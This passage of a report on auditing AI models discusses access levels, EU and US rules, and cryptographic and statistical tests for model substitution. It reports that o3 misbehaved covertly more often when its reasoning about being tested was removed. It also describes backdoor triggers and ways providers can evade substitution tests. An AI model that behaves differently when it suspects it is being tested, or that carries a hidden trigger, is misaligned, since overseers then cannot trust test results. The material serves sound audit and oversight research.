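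Real audits have mostly stayed near AL1, but with less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they follow the AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Developers have already granted some parts of AL2. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data and see log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of their safeguards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box test by outside evaluators on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). They thought leading developers could offer AL2 immediately.

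### The case for deeper access

Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. both rely on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and others. Casper's group argued that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, that their choice of inputs biases the result, and that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can mistake the cause of a behaviour. They wanted auditors to have white-box access and information about how the developer built the model.

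Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or signal appears. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by luck. In the running case, a three-token trigger would be one of $131{,}072^3$ combinations, about 2.3 quadrillion, and the auditor has 2,000 prompts. Extra time or documentation can't make up for that, and Charnock and colleagues use backdoors as an example of why the kinds of access can't simply replace one another.

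A newer argument concerns models that notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI, an AI auditing institute. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The rate moved in the expected direction both times, so the act of editing alone is unlikely to explain the changes. If test awareness affected the model in the running case as much as it affected o3 in the first comparison, 100 rule-breaking replies in the test would correspond to about 183 in real use.

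A black-box auditor can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning halfway through a reply. Reading the reasoning isn't enough either, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Outsiders would need access similar to Anthropic's to check these figures.

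Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness of tests, it wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. It also proposes that outsiders get whatever access the internal testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

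Apollo disagrees here with Charnock and colleagues, who place activations at the top of their scale, beyond the current state of the art. The definition of "state of the art" matters because the Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art evaluations. If regulators adopt Apollo's definition, signatories may have to give outside evaluators access that no developer was known to have given as of January. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because it would be one of the evaluators receiving access. But much of its evidence comes from developers' own reports, so the problem itself is hard to dismiss. It is still unclear whether evaluators need activations in every audit or only when they have reason to suspect that a model is holding back.

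### The security objections

Besides leaked secrets, developers worry that a dishonest auditor could use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also mention that auditors who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Audits also take staff time, and a long one could delay a release, or the model could change so much during it that the results no longer apply.

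Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove safety training. Read-only access to internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary querying rates high for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, so even AL1 carries some risk. The ratings rest on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

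Few of the incidents in the RUSI report involve outside evaluators. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Approving the researchers did not protect the weights once copies existed outside the company. Access through an API would have prevented this kind of leak, because an API never sends out the weights.

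Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks with measures that banks, medicines regulators and other industries already use for inspections. That seems right for documents and black-box tests but less certain for AL3, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original and because nobody had tried outside white-box testing on a closed model when they wrote their paper. Double-blind evaluations and secure enclaves, which later sections cover, are meant to give auditors access to a model's internals without letting them take anything away.

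### Contracts and supervised access

Until such techniques are in routine use, developers and auditors depend mostly on rules about what people may do. The table covers the main ones.

| Limit | What it prevents | What nobody outside can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, often with a duty to delete data | Open publication or sale of secrets, since the developer can sue | Whether the auditor deleted every copy, and what its staff remember at their next client |
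| Accounts that expire and open only what the task requires | Use after the audit ends, including by someone who steals a password | What the auditor does with material it saved while the account worked |
| Logging switched off | The developer reading the auditor's prompts afterwards | Whether every log is really off |
| Work at the developer's offices | Files leaving the building | Whether the machines on show run the same model that customers use |
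| Vetted staff | Known conflicts of interest and known security risks | Undisclosed ties, and changes of loyalty later |
| Developer's review before publication | Accidental release of secrets or dangerous details | Whether a missing passage was secret or merely embarrassing |

The developer runs the servers, so it can check that an account has expired, but the auditor has to trust the developer that logging is off. Similarly, the developer cannot check how the auditor uses information it has already received. A contract can penalize misuse, but only if the developer finds out about it, and a trade secret used to improve a rival's model may leave no trace.

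Some of these limits conflict. To stop theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that the developer record the auditor's sessions and review its patterns of queries. But an auditor with secret prompts needs the developer not to record them. The developer could instead record when and how much the auditor queries but not the text, which would reveal bulk copying without storing the test. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to record no more than that.

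Developers' statements about their own tests raise a similar problem. OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues count such assurances, which take little effort and leak almost nothing, as a minimal form of disclosure. But OpenAI gave this one in place of the internal results, and METR could not confirm it without them. The assurance does put OpenAI on record, so a later leak or investigation could show the statement to be false.

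Review before publication deserves the most suspicion because it gives the subject of an audit some control over the findings. In the Hugging Face investigation described earlier, OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the researchers' report. Redacting some material, such as working jailbreaks, is reasonable. A good contract would limit redaction to agreed categories and require the published report to mark and explain each cut. In the running case, the count from 0 to 2,000 contains nothing secret, so a review clause could only delay or suppress it.

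Under all of these limits, the auditor in the running example would work for 20 business days through a temporary account, with logging turned off, and then report the count. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, as they do in an ordinary API test. The limits would give the regulator better legal remedies if someone cheated, but would not make cheating easier to detect.

### The EU's power to demand access

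A contract requires the developer's consent, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) without that consent. Under the AI Act's *Article 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The developer must then give access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

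The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, which is close to Apollo's parity principle. The developer may not attach constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

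Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and each decision must specify the means, components and conditions. The Commission could therefore decide to access model weights on the developer's own machines instead of receiving a copy. The Regulation has no rule on which arrangement the Commission should prefer.

Only Commission staff and independent experts appointed by the Commission see this material. An expert must declare interests, keep sensitive information confidential under Article 78 of the Act, and maintain security protocols, which the Commission assesses before appointing them. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect business secrets. When judging independence, the Commission must also consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but could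 be awkward to apply, because the most experienced evaluators tend to have such contracts. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with all the leading developers.

Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality rule, protects legitimate trade secrets. It fits a wider pattern described in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026). More sensitive information goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential, while the public gets items such as a summary of the training content. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that developers can abuse the protection by claiming that basic facts about a system are proprietary.

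When the Commission opens proceedings under the Regulation that could end in a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. In the same proceedings, the accused developer has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted files on its behalf, but they may not share the contents with the developer.

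The rule on logging addresses the problem of secret prompts by letting the Commission require the developer to disable any logging that could record its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Regulation sets no procedure for confirming that the developer has complied. But the Commission is better placed to check than a private auditor, because it can also demand access to the infrastructure, where its experts could look for logging that is still running. It may not have enough staff for this. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

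### Government testing by agreement

The best-known European test so far has not relied on these powers. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic announced the model in April, and more than three months after the company agreed in principle in June. In the meantime, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to press for access. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

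Neither side has published the terms, so outsiders don't know what ENISA can see or how that information is protected. Anthropic has a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. The Next Web points out that different versions can produce different results. Readers of ENISA's findings will therefore need to know which one it tested.

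Britain and the United States also test models by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the terms stay private, the public will have trouble judging what a government test covered.

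### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's safety requirements, which include publishing and following a safety framework and protecting unreleased weights from theft. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

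The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require review on its own premises. The law therefore permits most of the contractual limits listed in the table. An auditor that can't take anything away will find it harder to defend its findings later, although its report must describe the methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

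Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. If officials obtain an unredacted copy, the Act exempts it from public-records requests. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the full findings.

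A developer that skips the audit or makes a materially false statement about its safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine may matter less than the publicity to a company that spends far more than that to train one model. The Act also forbids contracts that stop employees who work on safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but outside auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements have no equivalent protection.

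### The White House Accord

The first deadline for outside auditors comes from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

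According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

None of those dates concerns what the auditor may see. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company and its auditor will have to settle access and confidentiality between themselves. One company could give its auditor activations and another only policy documents, and both could truthfully say they had hired an independent auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce these differences. For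 now, each auditor reports to its client company's board, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January.

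## Showing that the tested model is the one in use

An auditor's findings apply only to the model it tested, however much access it had. Model substitution means testing or advertising one model and serving another. The usual motive is cost: a smaller model needs fewer chips, and so does a quantised one, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more innocent cause, in which a busy service passes some requests to a variant with spare capacity. In the running case, either kind of swap would leave the regulator with an accurate count for a model that customers don't use.

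The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and it tested 24 endpoints from three of them, where an endpoint is one model offered by one service. Eleven endpoints failed a check that compares replies to special prompts with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical test correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful behaviour were sometimes well below the official model's and sometimes nearly double, so a safety test run through a reseller could make the official model look safer or more harmful than it is.

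Zhang and colleagues treat a failed check as evidence of a swap, but not proof, and they studied only resellers. A developer that swapped its own model would be harder to catch because there is no separate official service to compare it with.

### Fixing the model with a commitment

A developer can at least fix in advance which model it will be accountable for by publishing a commitment, a short value that binds the developer to a secret file without revealing the file. The SHA-256 digest from the first section needs one addition to serve as a commitment.

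1. The developer picks a random 256-bit number, the salt, and keeps it secret.
2. It joins the salt $s$ to the weights file $W$ and hashes the result: $C = H(s \,\|\, W)$, where $\|$ means "followed by".
3. It signs $C$ and publishes it with the date, before the test begins.
4. To open the commitment later, it gives $s$ and $W$ to a checker, who recomputes the hash and compares it with $C$.

The commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a different salt and file that give the same $C$. This holds because nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The commitment is hiding if $C$ does not help anyone learn what the file contains, which depends on the salt.

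Without a salt, anyone who has the hash can confirm a guess about the file's contents. If the secret file contains only a temperature setting between 0.0 and 2.0, in steps of 0.1, an outsider can hash all 21 possibilities and see which one matches. Nobody could guess 400 gigabytes of weights from scratch, but an outsider who suspects that the developer has relabelled an openly available model could check by hashing that model's file. A regulator might welcome such a check, but it still leaks information. With a salt, the outsider would also have to guess a 256-bit random number.

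### Opening one part of a commitment

A Merkle tree commits to many files with one value and lets the developer open them separately, whereas a single hash of all the files forces it to open everything or nothing. For example, a developer might commit to its weights, its system prompt (the hidden instructions placed before a customer's text), its safety filter and its sampling settings. It would give each file its own salt, hash each salted file, then hash the digests in pairs until one value, the root, remains.

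```
                  R
            /           \
         h12             h34
        /    \          /    \
      h1      h2      h3      h4
   weights  system  safety  sampling
            prompt  filter  settings
```

Here $h_4 = H(s_4 \,\|\, F_4)$, where $F_4$ is the settings file, and the other three leaves have the same form. Then $h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$ and $R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$. The developer publishes only $R$.

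To open the sampling settings, the developer gives the auditor $F_4$, $s_4$, $h_3$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_4$ from the first two, combines it with $h_3$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks the result against $R$. If the developer had altered the settings, $h_4$ would be different and the result would not match $R$. The auditor learns nothing useful about the other three files, because it sees only digests protected by salts.

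Opening a piece takes little extra data, even for a large model. If the developer cut its 400 gigabytes of weights into one-megabyte pieces, the tree would have 400,000 leaves, and opening one would take 19 extra digests, or 608 bytes. A regulator could ask for random pieces and compare them with the weights loaded on a server, but each check would expose a megabyte of the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, covered in later sections, can use committed weights without revealing them.

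### What a commitment leaves open

Fine-tuning a model, re-quantising it or changing a single weight produces a new commitment. The new value does not show whether the developer fixed a trivial fault or replaced the whole model. A developer that runs 8-bit weights on some machines and 16-bit weights on others needs two commitments. One that updates its model every week needs a new commitment each week, and the regulator has to decide which updates call for a new audit.

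A commitment also covers only what went into it. If the developer committed to the weights alone, it could rewrite the system prompt, loosen the safety filter or raise the temperature after the audit, and the published value would still match. The four-leaf tree covers these too, so it needs a new root whenever anyone edits the prompt.

More seriously, publishing $R$ doesn't show that the committed files are the ones running on the servers. The developer could commit to one model, show the auditor another and sell a third. Someone has to open the commitment and compare it with the live system. The European Commission could do this because it has the power to demand weights and infrastructure, but a private auditor usually can't. Cai and colleagues favour secure enclaves, hardware that can report which software it is running, but point out that customers would still need a trustworthy source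 for the right hash. Bucknall and colleagues expect cryptographic links between tested and deployed versions only in the longer term. Until then, most auditors have to judge from the outputs whether the deployed model is the one that was tested.

### Comparing two sets of replies

To check whether two models are the same, auditors compare many replies at once, because even identical models may answer the same prompt differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services offering two open models and to their own copies, with every model set to always pick its top-scoring token. The replies never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

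Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw one set of replies from a trusted reference and one from the service under test. They count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and call this count $k$. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the service, the test statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

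The three terms measure the average match among the reference replies, among the service's replies, and between the two sets. Suppose each reply is one word, the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the service gives each answer half the time. The averages are 0.68, 0.5 and 0.5, so the statistic is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. If the two behaved alike, the statistic would differ from zero only by chance.

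To allow for chance, the auditor can shuffle all the replies, split them into two new sets and recompute the statistic, repeating this many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the two models are the same. This test wrongly rejects an honest service about one time in 20.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with ten replies of at most 50 tokens to each. Their test detected quantised and watermarked versions of a model (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected a model that had been briefly fine-tuned on computer code, although the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

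They then audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider saw the results before publication. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since a mistake in the sampling code can also change the replies.

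Outsiders can run this test on an open model because they can download the reference. For a closed model, an auditor could use replies from its own audit session as the reference, much as Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with itself at an earlier date. In the running case, the auditor would collect ten replies to each of 25 everyday prompts during the audit. Months later, it would buy another ten replies to each prompt through an ordinary customer account. The developer would disclose only text. Both sessions would need the same system prompt, filters and sampling settings, so a version with its safeguards removed could not serve as the reference.

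### Ranking one reply among many

A dishonest service could notice the same prompt repeated ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2025) sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real user conversations. The test needs a copy of the claimed model, which generates 100 replies of its own to each prompt.

The copy also supplies a score. At each position in a reply, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. The auditor scores the service's reply and finds the fraction $r$ of the 100 local replies that score lower, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the $n$ fractions sorted from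 smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - u_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad u_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest fraction, and $u_i$ is where it would fall in a perfectly even spread.

The fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give about 0.02, the minimum for $n=4$. Four fractions of 0.9 give about 0.97, because the service's replies all rank near the top.

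Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and averaged the detection rate over every mixture of real and substituted replies, from all real to all substituted. The test's average detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training, and 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three open models. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The two-sample test did little better on those 8-bit versions.

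The rank test can be unaffected by trivial differences that cause false positives in the two-sample test. One service dropped the space at the start of every Mistral reply, and the two-sample test flagged the service every time. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

An auditor of a closed model has no copy of the weights, so the developer would have to generate and score the reference replies. The auditor would then have to trust the developer, which the test was meant to avoid. *DiFR* (2025) also explains that both tests compare overall patterns without reproducing the random choices behind a particular reply. They give evidence on whether the tested model is the one in use, but can't show that it produced any particular one of the auditor's 2,000 replies.

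### False alarms and deliberate evasion

Hidden system prompts cause false alarms in both tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, to a single space, a short stock phrase or a longer customer-service instruction. In 15 comparisons, the two-sample test wrongly reported a different model 10 times and the rank test 8 times. Wang and colleagues instead offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record how often it picks each one. A new system prompt rarely changes these preferences. This test gave one false alarm in 15 comparisons and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

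Whether those were false alarms depends on what the test is for. A customer who pays for a certain model may be satisfied if the weights are right. A safety regulator would also want to detect a system prompt that makes the same weights more willing to give dangerous instructions.

Other tests from 2026 are cheaper but also react to settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options even when asked to choose at random. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, cost less than five cents and detected most swaps among 16 models. For some models, though, a minor change of configuration also triggered an alarm. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a similar audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature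 8% of the time. It also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort went from minimal to high, so an auditor has to hold that setting fixed.

A dishonest provider can evade detection by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's replies with replies from its 8-bit version, the two-sample test did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues' test accepted a service that sent 60% of requests to GPT-5.4 mini instead of GPT-5.4. They argue that having to run the real model so often limits the provider's savings, but that is little reassurance to customers who get the cheaper model for most of their requests.

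A dishonest provider can also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. New, private prompts are the best defence. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices, and it passed on the prompts it had trained on but failed on new ones.

### Signatures in the logits

Full logits give a much sharper test. As explained earlier, every list of logits from a model of width $d$ lies in the same $d$-dimensional space, which the output matrix determines. Finlayson and colleagues use that space as a signature. The auditor collects $d$ independent lists and tries to write a new list as a weighted sum of them. The test statistic is the residual, the part that no weighted sum can reproduce. In the earlier toy model, the third list, $(2, -1, 1, 5)$, leaves no residual, but $(2, -1, 1, 4)$ leaves one, so it must have come from another model.

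On a small open model, the signature distinguished one saved version from those just before and after it in training. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. If the space changes as well, the update changed the output matrix.

The signature has two weaknesses. The developer must release full logits, which expose the output matrix up to the ambiguity described earlier, and anyone who has learned the space can invent lists that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) addresses the second weakness by using the ellipsoid described earlier, on which most models' logits lie. One full list of log-probabilities is enough to check the fit, and in tests on open models the right ellipsoid fitted better than the others by several orders of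 magnitude. Outsiders would struggle to work out the ellipsoid. For a width of 8,192, they would need about 33.6 million lists, at an estimated cost of $16 million, and the calculation might then take thousands of years.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that developers give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful reply. This would protect developers against forged evidence, but it would protect the public less well against a developer that secretly changes its model. The developer knows the ellipsoid, so it could adjust a cheaper model's outputs to fit. It could also retrain the earlier layers without changing the output matrix, and every list would still pass.

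| Test | Requests to the service | What it detects best | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample | 250 | Different models, heavy quantisation, fine-tuning | Replies from the tested model |
| Rank-based | 100 | Different models, hidden jailbreak prompts | Weights, or scores computed with them |
| Tool choice | 1,000 | Different models, despite most system prompts | Replies from the tested model, with tools |
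| Multiple choice | 250 | Different models | Replies from the tested model |
| Logit space | $d$ full lists once, then one per check | Changes to the output matrix | Full logits or log-probabilities |
| Ellipsoid | One full list per check | Changes to the output matrix | Full log-probabilities, and the ellipsoid for a third party |

In the running case, the two-sample test and the commitment would work best together. The developer would publish the root of its four-leaf tree before the audit, and the auditor would later compare 250 ordinary replies with those from the audit. A mismatch would give the regulator grounds to demand that the developer open the commitment and explain the difference. Neither step would catch a model that differs from the audited one only when a hidden trigger appears, unless someone compared the committed weights with the ones on the servers.

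## Checking outputs by running the model again

The statistical tests in the previous section compare many replies at once, so they can't tie any single reply to the audited model. A checker who holds the weights can do so by replay, which means running the same model again on the same input and comparing the result with the recorded output. In the running example, the checker would check whether the committed model would have produced each of the 2,000 replies.

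For every reply, the server records the prompt, the reply's tokens, the sampling settings and the random seed. The seed is a number that determines all the program's "random" draws, so anyone who knows it can repeat them.

The checker gives the model the prompt and the whole recorded reply at once. The model returns logits for every position, each calculated from the recorded text before it, and the checker works out which token the seed would have picked there. If the checker generated a new reply instead and chose a different token from the server at position 40, every later token would continue a different text, and comparing the rest would be pointless. *DiFR* estimates that a server can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one, so replaying the audit's million tokens should cost a few dollars at most.

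### Why honest runs differ

Two honest runs with the same seed can still disagree, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the result. If each sum is rounded to three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their weights on each token, can vary more, since other people's requests can affect which weights a token uses. In an experiment cited in *DiFR*, a Qwen model that always picked its top-scoring token produced 80 different replies when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

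Rounding errors can change which token the model picks only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the replies diverged. At about 95% of the points mapped, every reply that reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for Llama 3.1 8B running on the researchers' own machines. A checker therefore can't reject a reply over one mismatch, and needs a way to tell a near-tie from a token the model would not have chosen.

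### Scoring one token

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, measures how far the recorded token was from winning. It relies on a common way of drawing tokens, the Gumbel-max rule. The program uses the seed to produce a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logit $z_i$ after multiplying by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

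The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, so each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. Once the seed is fixed, the choice is no longer random.

The checker regenerates the same $g_i$, computes its own logits and finds its own winner $c$. If the record shows token $r$, the margin is the gap between their totals:

$$m = (z_c + T g_c) - (z_r + T g_r)$$

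The margin is zero when the two agree. The next table shows an example for one position in a reply, with a temperature of 1 and only three possible tokens.

| Token | Random number | Server's logit | Server's total | Checker's logit | Checker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.29 | 4.00 | 4.29 | 4.01 | **4.30** |
| coffee | 0.70 | 3.60 | **4.30** | 3.59 | 4.29 |
| soup | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

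The server picked "coffee", but the checker would have picked "tea". The margin between the two words' logits is $4.30 - 4.29 = 0.01$, which rounding easily explains. If the record had contained "soup", the margin would have been 3.80, which rounding could not plausibly explain.

Some servers drop unlikely tokens before drawing one. A recorded token that the checker's own filter would have dropped gets an infinite margin, so the checker caps all margins to stop one odd token from deciding the result. It then averages the margins over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The checker sets this threshold beforehand by scoring replies from servers known to be honest and picking a value that few of those scores exceed.

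Suppose an honest 500-token reply has ten mismatches with a margin of 0.1 each, so the average margin over all 500 tokens is 0.002. A 4-bit copy of the same model might produce 35 mismatches with an average margin of 0.7, which raises the average over all tokens to 0.049. A threshold of 0.01 would separate the two. These figures are close to the ones in *DiFR*, where 4-bit models still produced the checker's token 92% to 93% of the time, so counting matches alone would discard most of the evidence. Even a server using the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that the random numbers make no difference.

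### Activation fingerprints

Tokens are coarse evidence of whether the server ran the right model, because a degraded model usually outputs the same token as the original. An activation fingerprint, a compressed record of the activations behind each token, gives finer evidence. The server saves the fingerprint, and the checker compares it with one from its own run.

Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random matrix $P$ that the server and the checker generate from a shared seed. If $a$ is the server's list of activations for one token, the fingerprint is the much shorter list $f = Pa$. The checker computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances.

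Take a model with four activations per token and a matrix that reduces them to two:

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the server's activations are $(3, 1, 2, 0)$, the fingerprint is $(3, 2)$. An honest checker with slightly different rounding might get $(3.02, 0.98, 2, 0)$, whose fingerprint, $(3, 2.02)$, is 0.02 away from the server's. A different model with activations $(2, 1, 3, -1)$ has the fingerprint $(2.5, 2.5)$, which is about 0.71 away from the server's.

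*TOPLOC*, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes them as a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes for the same tokens. In its original tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt and precision without a false alarm. In the later tests of Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed small changes such as quantisation, so the comparison of the two methods used thresholds fitted to each model.

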